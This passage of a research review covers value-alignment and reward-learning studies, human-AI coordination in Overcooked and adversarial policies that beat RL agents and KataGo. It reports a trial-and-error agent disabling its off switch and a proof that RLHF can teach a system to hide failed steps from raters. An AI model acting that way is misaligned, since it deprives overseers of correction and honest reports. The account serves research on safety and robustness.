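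They therefore had the robot learn the planner from data. They used a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward function, imitates step-by-step planning and produces a policy. If the rewards are known, the robot adjusts the network until its output matches what the person did. If they are unknown, the robot freezes the network and adjusts the rewards instead.

Because of the theorem, the method also has to assume something about the person. Both versions assume that she plans the same way in similar tasks. Version A also assumes that her rewards are known in some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 of these, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. Version B has no known rewards but assumes that she is close to rational. It first trains the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

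All the demonstrations came from simulation. Twelve programs moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One program was perfectly rational and five had biases. Two of these overvalued immediate rewards, one of them giving in to nearby temptations and the other taking detours to avoid them. One saw only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers measured how much of the maximum reward the robot earned when it planned with the rewards it had inferred. These are averages calculated from their full results:

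| Robot's model of the person | All 12 | 6 without noise | 6 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect rationality | 67% | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes noisy rationality | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned (version A) | 90% | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned (version B) | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect rationality | 72% | 96% | 48% |

Among the networks, learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was "dwarfed" by the cost of using a network at all. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, against 86.9% for version A and 86.2% for version B. (The detailed results give 88.5% for version B and list 86.2% for a variant of it.)

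That conclusion is too pessimistic for noisy demonstrators. The exact planner did better than the learned ones on all six demonstrators without noise, even though five were biased. But it earned only 8.7% with the ordinary noisily rational one, so the learned planners did better overall. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have beaten them, but the results don't include one.

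Without its initial training on a rational agent, Version B earned only about 3% of the possible reward, and a variant earned a negative reward. One would expect this from the theorem, since the initial training gave the robot its assumption that people try to get what they want. The researchers recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known human biases. They also acknowledged that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

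### People with wrong beliefs about how things work

Another approach is to choose one kind of mistake and model it well. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, considered people who plan sensibly but misunderstand what their actions do. For example, a driver who underestimates inertia skids on an icy road, though her steering would have been fine if the car had responded as she expected. If the robot can work out how she expected the car to respond, it can use that to infer where she was trying to go.

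The method assumes that she is noisily rational and that the value of an action to her is

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

V(s′) is the value of the next state, and the expectation uses the rules she believes in rather than the real ones. The robot watches her do tasks with known rewards and looks for the rules that make her actions most probable. It needs several tasks with different goals, because her behavior on a single task would also fit a world in which every button leads straight to the goal. Once the robot has learned her rules, it can help her with a new task without knowing the goal. It predicts where she expects each action to take her and chooses the action that will actually take her there.

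Reddy and colleagues first tried this on simulated users. One had mixed up the four direction buttons on a 7-by-7 grid, and the robot learned the mix-up and corrected for it. Another believed that a moving object has no inertia, and the robot recovered that belief. They also tested whether the method helps with inferring rewards. Ordinary IRL learned the wrong rewards from a user who had mixed up the buttons but learned accurate ones when given the user's beliefs. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked much worse, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

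They then tested the assistance on 12 real people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Each played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. The robot compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that participants played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With help, they landed successfully far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

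The study is good evidence that the help was useful, but weaker evidence that the robot had learned what people believed. The help reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander is also easier to fly for someone who understands the game perfectly but has slow reactions. Comparing the help with a game that only ran more slowly would have shown whether the lower speed explained the benefit. The study with people also didn't test reward inference, which matters more for value alignment.

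### When a person may or may not be teaching

In the CIRL games, the human often chose her actions to teach the robot. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether she is teaching it. They call a person *literal* if she simply pursues her goal and *pedagogic* if she tries to show the robot what the goal is. They also call a robot literal or pedagogic, according to which kind of person it assumes it is learning from.

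In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. It starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed, a literal woman takes either route equally often, while a pedagogic woman always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement. After seeing her take the pavement, a literal robot concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 67%, while a pedagogic robot is certain of it. If she is in fact literal and the grass is allowed, half her walks will wrongly convince the pedagogic robot that it is forbidden. A literal robot that watches a pedagogic woman only learns less than it could.

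Milli and Dragan proved a general version of this for any game in which both players receive the same payoff U. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, and H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof takes one step for each inequality. R₁ is by definition the best response to H₁. A pedagogic human by definition does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. R₀ is the best response to H₀. Therefore, a literal robot with a pedagogic human always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human.

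This does not settle which robot to build. Suppose the four payoffs are 10, 5, 4 and 3.9, in the order above. Being wrong about the human lowers the pedagogic robot's payoff by only 0.1, but lowers the literal robot's by 5. The literal robot has the better worst case, but the pedagogic robot would do better on average unless nearly everyone were literal.

The experiment gave a stronger reason to prefer the literal robot. It used data from 60 people whom Ho and colleagues had recruited on Mechanical Turk for an earlier study of teaching. The participants moved through a grid with tiles in three colors. Each color could be safe or lose them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and also earned money for the learner's later score. Milli and Dragan then had literal and pedagogic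 robots guess the reward function from the participants' moves.

The literal robot did better with both groups, although its lead with the people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant. This was unexpected because the pedagogic robot used a leading model from cognitive science that Ho and colleagues had fitted to the same people. With simulated humans who followed that model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, as the theory predicts.

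Only 70% of the real people trying to teach fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mix explains only part of the result, since the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

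Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan explained this by showing that a model can be better at predicting behavior and worse at inferring what people want. In a version of their example with drinks, coffee lovers take coffee twice and water once, while tea lovers take tea four times and water twice. Model 1 correctly says that each group takes water a third of the time. Model 2 wrongly says that tea lovers take water two thirds of the time, so it predicts their behavior less well. Now the robot sees someone take water. With model 1 it thinks both tastes equally likely, and with model 2 it thinks a tea lover twice as likely. Since two of the three people who took water were tea lovers, model 2 gives the better answer. The probability of getting all nine people's tastes right is 4/27 with model 2 and 1/8 with model 1. (The paper has 8/81 instead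 of 4/27, which would reverse the result.)

The example works only because the robot's starting belief is that the two tastes are equally common, though two thirds of the observations came from tea lovers. With the right starting belief, model 1 would be better for both purposes. The example still shows that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to judge a human model. Milli and Dragan suggested building simpler robots that are easier for people to teach.

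### What the state of a room reveals

A robot can also learn preferences from people it has never seen act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues pointed out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. Rohin Shah was a graduate student at the center, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019).

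In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact. Suppose it knows that she has crossed the room five times and that her shortest route leads through the vase. If she didn't care about vases and had a 1/2 chance of walking into this one on each crossing, it would have survived with probability 1/32. If she did care, it would almost certainly have survived. Seeing the vase intact therefore multiplies the robot's odds that she cares by about 32. The room contains no such evidence about carpets, because it would look the same whether or not she liked walking on them.

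The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It assumes that Alice is noisily rational and that her reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ. The probability of the observed state s₀ is then

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum runs over every history τ of a chosen length T that ends in s₀. The algorithm looks for the weights that make this probability as large as possible:

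1. It starts with a guess at θ.
2. It works out how a person with those weights would have behaved over the last T steps.
3. It weights each history that ends in s₀ by its probability.
4. It adjusts θ to make the likelier histories more probable, and repeats the process.

The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice stated, with a number λ setting the balance between them.

The researchers tested the method only in simulation, on small grids they had designed to show what it can and can't do. They compared it with a robot that followed only the stated reward, one that was also penalized for changing any feature of the room, and one that used *relative reachability*, a method by Krakovna and colleagues that penalizes a robot for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

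| Task | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no stated reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries, as stated | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
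| Keep a train supplied with batteries, not stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

RLSP was the only method that learned both what Alice wanted done and what she wanted left alone. In the apple task, the robot inferred from two apples in a basket that she wanted apples picked. In the battery task, it saw that one of two batteries was gone and that the train was still running, and concluded that she wanted the train to run. Because the evidence didn't distinguish between that and a dislike of batteries, it also wrongly concluded that she disliked batteries, though this did no harm in that task.

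RLSP failed when the vase was far from Alice's route. She could never have broken it, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked into it. The robot did avoid this vase if it didn't know where Alice had started, because she passed the vase in some of the histories it then considered.

The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but underestimates how much she wants other things done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick two apples, it will probably infer that she doesn't care much for apples.

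In these tests the robot had an exact model of how the world works and a hand-written list of relevant features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with neural networks, including some that trace a person's likely actions backward from the observed state. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, their program reproduced a skill from a single state. That state came from another program already trained in the skill, so again the test involved no people.

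### Avoiding side effects without a model of people

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, approached side effects without asking what anyone wants. Turner and Tadepalli were at Oregon State University, and the center supported the work. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the robot extra goals, which can be random, and penalizes it for changing how well it could achieve them. If Qᵢ(s, a) is how much reward the robot could collect for extra goal i after taking action a, the penalty is

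Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)|.

The robot then maximizes R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, wait).

Suppose there are three extra goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 to the robot if it waits, and 0, 6 and 5 if it walks through the vase. The penalty is 10 + 0 + 1 = 11 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, as in most of the paper's tests, the robot loses 0.67 × 11/20, or about 0.37. If reaching the door is worth 1 and a detour lowers that by only a few hundredths, the robot takes the detour. It doesn't need to know that anyone likes vases, because breaking things tends to affect many possible goals at once.

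The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. Avoiding shutdown makes the robot better able to achieve almost every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small simulated grids. The robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, blocking a pallet on its way to someone, and rescuing a vase only to put it back on the conveyor belt that would destroy it. AUP passed all five tests and relative reachability passed three. As few as five random goals were enough. But AUP passed the off-switch test only when the robot had a perfect model of the grid and could plan several steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error disabled the switch, because the penalty covered only one step ahead and missed most of the effect. The designer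 must also choose λ carefully, because in these grids a robot with λ above 1 never reached its goal.

RLSP and AUP have nearly opposite weaknesses. RLSP can distinguish changes that Alice wants from ones she doesn't, so it used the batteries, whereas AUP discourages both. But AUP requires no model of how people behave, no list of relevant features and no human history. It would probably protect both the vase far from Alice's route and the oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues gave the oxygen as an example of something that people value but that RLSP would miss, because people didn't put it there. Neither paper tested the two methods against each other. AUP seems safer for a robot with little information about its owner, provided that the robot's task doesn't require large changes.

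AUP is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows other scores in place of the values Qᵢ and adjusts λ while the system runs. This gives a long-run guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur.

### One formula for many kinds of evidence

By 2020, the center and others had methods for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, written rewards, the off switch and the state of a room. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that nearly all of them can use the same formula. Whatever a person does, the robot treats it as a choice c from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behavior, so that the robot can calculate its reward r. The person is noisily rational:

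P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options in C. Only the options and the translation differ from one kind of evidence to another:

| Evidence | Options the person had | What the robot evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors she saw | Each behavior |
| Demonstration | Everything she could have shown | Each behavior |
| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | Stopping now or carrying on |
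| Written reward function | Every function she could have written | The behavior each one produces |
| State of the room | Every state she could have left | The histories that lead to each one |

The formula lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying the probabilities. It also shows how to learn more from familiar events, such as the woman turning the robot off. The robot should then learn to avoid whatever it was about to do, so that she doesn't have to stop it again. Jeon and colleagues had to modify some earlier methods to fit the formula, including those for learning from the off switch and from the state of the room.

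They warned that the robot may be wrong about which options a person has. If the woman is in another room and can't reach the switch, a robot that thinks she could have pressed it will take her inaction as approval. The formula also assumes noisy rationality, so it organizes the evidence but doesn't solve the problem of systematic mistakes.

Systematic mistakes can sometimes help a robot learn what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behavior reveals nothing about her preferences. An optimist risks the hole to reach the reward she values more, so a robot that knows she is an optimist learns more from her than from the rational person. The assistive bandit study had reached a similar conclusion about people who are bad at learning.

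### Models of the people who train language models

Developers of language models commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. Developers usually assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the noisily rational formula for two options. If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher.

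*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reviews how real judgments violate this model. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. They also disagree with one another, and if half always want the shorter answer and half the longer, the totals are the same as if everyone were indifferent. The review cites a result by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal what kinds of people are in such a mixture, and that rankings of at least three are necessary. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, more data of the same kind cannot remove this limit.

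A common remedy is to give each person a separate β, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. This accounts for differences in how careful people are, but not for mistakes they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the Bradley–Terry model to argue that collecting more judgments does not remove an error that many raters share, such as one caused by distressing working conditions. The reward model learns the error, and training can then amplify it. The argument is mathematical and its numbers are illustrative, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) questions whether people have settled preferences to report. It adapts a method from psychology in which experimenters secretly swap a person's choice and see whether she notices, and concludes that how developers ask may shape the answers they get.

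People also make mistakes because they don't see everything a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models a person who judges a system from partial observations. Even if her preferences are fixed, she may reward the system for making its work look better than it is, for instance by hiding a failed step. The paper proves that RLHF can produce this deception when developers wrongly assume that she sees everything. To interpret her judgments correctly, developers need a model of what she believes happened, much as the Lunar Lander robot needed a model of what players believed about the game.

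*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from one judgment to the next, so that training gives less weight to judgments that are probably biased. Earlier methods lowered β for every judgment made in a situation that invites bias, so they also discounted people who avoided the mistake. The new method needs a way to recognize biased judgments, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the judgments alone cannot provide one.

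## 2019: Experiments with deep reinforcement learning

Most of the center's reward-learning experiments used small grids, where a planner can work out the best action exactly. In 2019 its researchers also published two studies of *deep reinforcement learning*, which uses a neural network to store what an agent has learned. The agents didn't have to infer anyone's preferences, because each game provided a score. They had learned by practicing with copies of themselves, and the researchers tested how they would handle a different kind of player. In one study they played a cooking game with human partners, and in the other they played simulated sports against opponents trained to beat them.

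### Why practice with a copy can mislead

In *self-play*, an agent improves by playing with current or past versions of itself. The method had produced programs that beat experts at Go and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that self-play suits competitive games because a good agent prepares for its opponent's best reply, so a human mistake can only help it. In the paper's example, the agent picks a move that should earn it 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent errs. This reasoning doesn't apply to cooperative games, where the agent counts on its partner to play well. It picks a move that could earn them both 8 points, but they get 1 when the partner errs.

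Training with a copy of itself can also give an agent habits that its human partners don't share. Suppose two cooks score 1 if they walk around a counter in the same direction and 0 if they collide. If the agent goes clockwise with probability p, so does its copy, so going clockwise scores p on average and going counterclockwise scores 1 − p. The more common direction scores higher, so training reinforces it until the agent always goes that way. The agent then scores 1 every time with its copy, but averages only 0.5 with a person who is equally likely to go either way. An agent that watched her and followed could score almost 1.

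Carroll and colleagues mention a case from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Agents trained together had learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a convention that no human partner would immediately understand.

Assistance games have the same weakness, because the best pair of policies is only best if the human follows hers. In the cooking study, both players know the reward, which isolates this problem. Russell lists the study in the center's four-year review as one of its first attempts at assistance games with real people.

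### Five kitchens

The researchers built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. A player can move in four directions, wait, or use whatever is in front of them. There were five kitchens:

| Layout | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks share a small space and easily collide |
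| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to get past each other on a circular path |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | It is faster to pass onions over the counter than to carry them around it |

To model human players, the researchers recorded pairs of people from Mechanical Turk and kept 76 games, 12 to 17 per layout. They then used *behavioral cloning*, which trains a network to predict a person's next action from the current state of the game. They split each layout's recordings in half and trained a separate clone on each half. The first clone served as a practice partner, and the second stood in for a real person in the tests, so that agents that had practiced with the first would still face an unfamiliar partner.

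They compared four kinds of agent:

- The *self-play* agent practiced with itself.
- The *population-based* agent practiced in a group of three. After each round, the training program replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best one and randomly changed some of the copy's training settings.
- The *human-aware* agent practiced with the first clone, which it treated as part of the kitchen.
- The *imitation* agent was the first clone itself.

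In four of the five layouts, the human-aware agent began training through self-play and gradually switched to training with the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start often failed to learn to cook, because they could earn points by letting the clone do all the work.

The self-play and population-based agents did extremely well with their own kind. With the stand-in for a person, they scored far less and struggled to match even the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did much better than either, though not as well as an agent that had practiced with the stand-in itself. (The paper shows these scores in bar charts and doesn't give the numbers.)

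In two layouts, the researchers could also compute nearly perfect plans. A planner that assumed a perfect partner did well with a copy of itself but badly with the stand-in, partly because people move much less efficiently than it assumed. It did well with the stand-in when given an exact model of how the stand-in would act. When it used the first clone as its model instead, the planner and the stand-in often got stuck repeating the same moves for the rest of the game, because the researchers had made every player always choose its most likely action to keep the computation manageable. The human-aware agent, which had learned from the same imperfect clone, did much better.

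### Sixty human partners

The researchers tested the agents with 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one of three agents: self-play, population-based or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored highest in three layouts. In the other two, it scored about as well as the better of the other agents. Overall, it did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-based agent (p < 0.01). In some layouts, people scored significantly higher with it than other people had with each other.

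Before analyzing the results, the researchers removed 41 of about 300 games. In some, the participant had done nothing or the game had ended early. In others, the participant had mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Leaving out such games is reasonable when measuring cooperation, but people will also test the limits of real assistants, so the evidence for an advantage over self-play in ordinary use is only moderate.

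The agents' behavior suggests why the human-aware one did better. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while its human partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-based agents usually tried to move in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The human-aware agent took the shorter path when it was fetching a soup but tended to follow the person's choice of route when it was carrying onions.

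The differences were smaller with people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues thought this was because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the stand-in could not do. The human-aware agent had never trained with a partner who adapts, so it could not take advantage of that adaptation. It also did worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people.

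### Unfamiliar partners since 2019

Carroll and colleagues considered whether practicing with a clone helped only because a clone behaves more randomly than a trained agent and so exposes its partner to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training had not helped. But this was a weak test, because a population of three agents with the same network design offers little variety.

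In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind tried a more varied population of practice partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* introduced *fictitious co-play*, in which an agent practices with many separately trained self-play agents and with copies of them saved earlier in training, when they were less skilled. This agent scored higher with people than one that had practiced with a behavioral clone, and people preferred it. An agent can therefore learn to cooperate with people in *Overcooked* without human data if its practice partners are varied enough. This result supports the alternative explanation, but it doesn't show that ordinary self-play is enough.

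Training with partners of varied skill does not prepare an agent for a partner who wants something different. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds tomatoes to the kitchen and gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored her choices and added onions to her soup, which made it worthless. The agent again has to work out what the person wants, which is the part of an assistance game that the 2019 study left out.

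People also differ in their conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a training method that looks for several human-like conventions instead of one. In the paper's study of four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring, only the CoMeDi agent scored significantly above 3.25, the average with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

Other work at Berkeley still used a human model but needed less data to train it. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) assumed that people usually act closer to optimally than to randomly, so they started with a model of optimal play and adjusted it to fit human data. This took far less data than training a model from scratch.

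*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) is closer to the center's formal work. It applies the idea of noisy rationality to a person's whole policy instead of to each action separately. Unlike in the ordinary formula, a mistake now makes the same mistake more likely later, so an agent can learn a partner's habits during a single game. Agents using this model predicted people and cooperated with them as well as agents using clones did, with much less data. The method allows for consistent mistakes of the kind that mislead ordinary reward learning. It also avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because the agent already knows the reward and only has to learn how the person pursues it.

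Researchers have also tried to make agents easier for people to predict. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of *Overcooked* in which arrows show the agent's likely next moves.

The 2019 game and its clones of human players became standard tests. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still uses the clones in place of people. This makes experiments easy to run and compare, but the clones don't adapt to their partners as real people did in 2019. A method may therefore do better or worse with people than with the clones.

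In 2025, AssistanceZero addressed both parts of the problem at once. Like the human-aware cook, its Minecraft assistant trained with a model built partly from recordings of people, but it also had to infer what its partner was building.

### Opponents that win by falling over

Adam Gleave, a graduate student at the center, was frustrated with how researchers tested reinforcement learning. He told AXRP in 2020 that most control theory papers include guarantees that a system will work in a particular setting, while reinforcement learning researchers train an agent and see whether it seems to do the right thing. He wanted a way to search for the worst case.

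Earlier attacks on trained agents had slightly altered the images the agents received. Gleave found this unrealistic, because anyone who can tamper with a robot's sensors has easier ways to break it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues limited the attacker to controlling another player in the same game. The attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes and see the victim's actions, but not the inside of its network. The victim's policy stays fixed, which is realistic for safety-critical systems because engineers often freeze them after testing so that further training can't introduce new faults.

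Since the victim never changes, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. If the attacker takes action a in state s, the probabilities of the next state are

T_attacker(s, a) = T(s, a, a_victim), where a_victim is drawn from π_victim(· | s).

Holding one agent fixed turns a two-player game into an ordinary MDP for the other. The attacker uses this step to find the fixed agent's weaknesses, whereas Carroll and colleagues had used it to train a helpful partner for a fixed model of a person.

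The victims came from OpenAI, where Bansal and colleagues had trained them by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The games took place in the MuJoCo simulator:

| Game | Victims | How the adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 3 | As goalkeeper, it stays near the goal and the victim fails to score |
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 | The victim fails to run past it to the finish line |
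| Sumo Humans | 3 | It is still standing when the victim falls |
| Sumo Ants | 4 | The same, with four-legged bodies |

Each adversary began with a random network and received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Its training took about eight hours on four processor cores and ran for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's total. Gleave told AXRP that he had expected this to fail against such capable opponents, but his collaborator Michael Dennis kept trying until it worked.

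In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games, while OpenAI's own blocker won 47%. It lay on the ground in a contorted position without ever standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper also collapsed and wriggled on the ground instead of trying to block the ball. In Sumo Humans, an adversary that fell would lose, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than OpenAI's best opponents did.

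The adversaries won by finding particular positions that caused the victims to fail, not just by behaving unusually. Opponents that moved randomly or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, though they won up to 50% in Kick and Defend.

### Hiding the adversary

To check that the adversary was winning through what the victim saw, the researchers fed the victim a fixed, typical starting position in place of its opponent's real one. They also tried to defend the victim by training it further against both the adversary and the normal opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, the opponents won these shares of games:

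| Runner | Normal blocker | Original adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Unable to see its opponent | 78% | At most 1% |
| Retrained against both | 57% | About 10% |

Hiding the opponent made the runner worse against the normal blocker but almost unbeatable for the adversary, which could stop the runner only through what the runner saw. The results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the normal runner, the runner that can't see its opponent beats the adversary, and the normal blocker beats the runner that can't see. Self-play works best when skill forms a single ranking, so that an agent that can beat its latest version can also beat the earlier ones. Gleave and colleagues had expected soccer and sumo to be mostly like this, since professionals reliably beat amateurs.

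The study connects most closely to the center's formal work where Gleave and colleagues contrasted the runner with an ideal Bayesian agent, which free information never hurts. The runner did far worse when it could see its opponent, so theorems about ideal agents, such as the off-switch result, may not predict how a trained network behaves. However, the study didn't test whether trained agents defer to people, and it used none of the center's results on assistance games. Russell's review presents the study as a demonstration of a view many at the center held, that systems which seem reliable may have serious hidden faults.

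The researchers also recorded activity inside the victims' networks. The adversaries caused patterns that were very unlikely with normal opponents, and slightly less likely than those caused by random movement. Gleave's best guess was that the victims had learned to react to features such as the direction a goalkeeper is facing. An adversary might exaggerate such a feature so much that the kicker loses its balance when it reacts normally. He stressed that nobody really understood the mechanism.

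Attacks worked less well in Sumo Ants than in Sumo Humans. The adversary controls 15 of the numbers that the victim observes in Sumo Ants, compared with 24 in Sumo Humans. The result fits the idea that more complex observations leave more room for attack, but ants also have four legs and are harder to knock over.

Retraining protected the runner only against the adversary it had trained with. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new adversary won at least as often as the old one had, but now by lying where the runner would trip over it. Gleave and colleagues took the change in tactics as a hopeful sign that the retrained runner was harder to confuse, and thought that more rounds of training might help.

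### Superhuman Go programs

OpenAI's simulated athletes were much less skilled than people, and more skilled agents might not have had the same weaknesses. Gleave told AXRP that he expected similar attacks to work on a neural network that played Go. He thought they would be much harder against a program that also looked ahead, because the attacker would have to keep fooling the program even after its search reached the consequences of a bad move.

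*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Russell, Dennis and Levine again took part, but Gleave by then worked at FAR AI, a nonprofit research institute. Go players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture groups of stones by enclosing them. The team trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's own network to predict replies.

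The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer play. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. Giving KataGo a simple rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

The team then attacked the version with this rule and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often remained more than 99% confident of winning until one move before the capture. These are the adversary's results against the original program, without the passing rule:

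| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Gleave was therefore right that looking ahead makes an attack harder, but looking ahead wasn't a practical defense.

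The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost certain to win. The same method worked against other leading Go programs.

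### Three defenses

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began running 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary was winning again, taking 47% of games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defense and two others. They expected Go to be a favorable case because the programs are far better than people, the opponent has a limited number of legal moves, and an amateur can quickly learn to avoid the trap.

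One of their defenses was a longer contest in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a program based on a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers tried this because most Go programs use convolutional networks, which combine local patterns, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make them misjudge large rings.

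All three defenses failed against new attacks, even when the defending program examined 65,536 positions per move:

| Defense | Games a new adversary won |
|---|---|
| KataGo's training on attack positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

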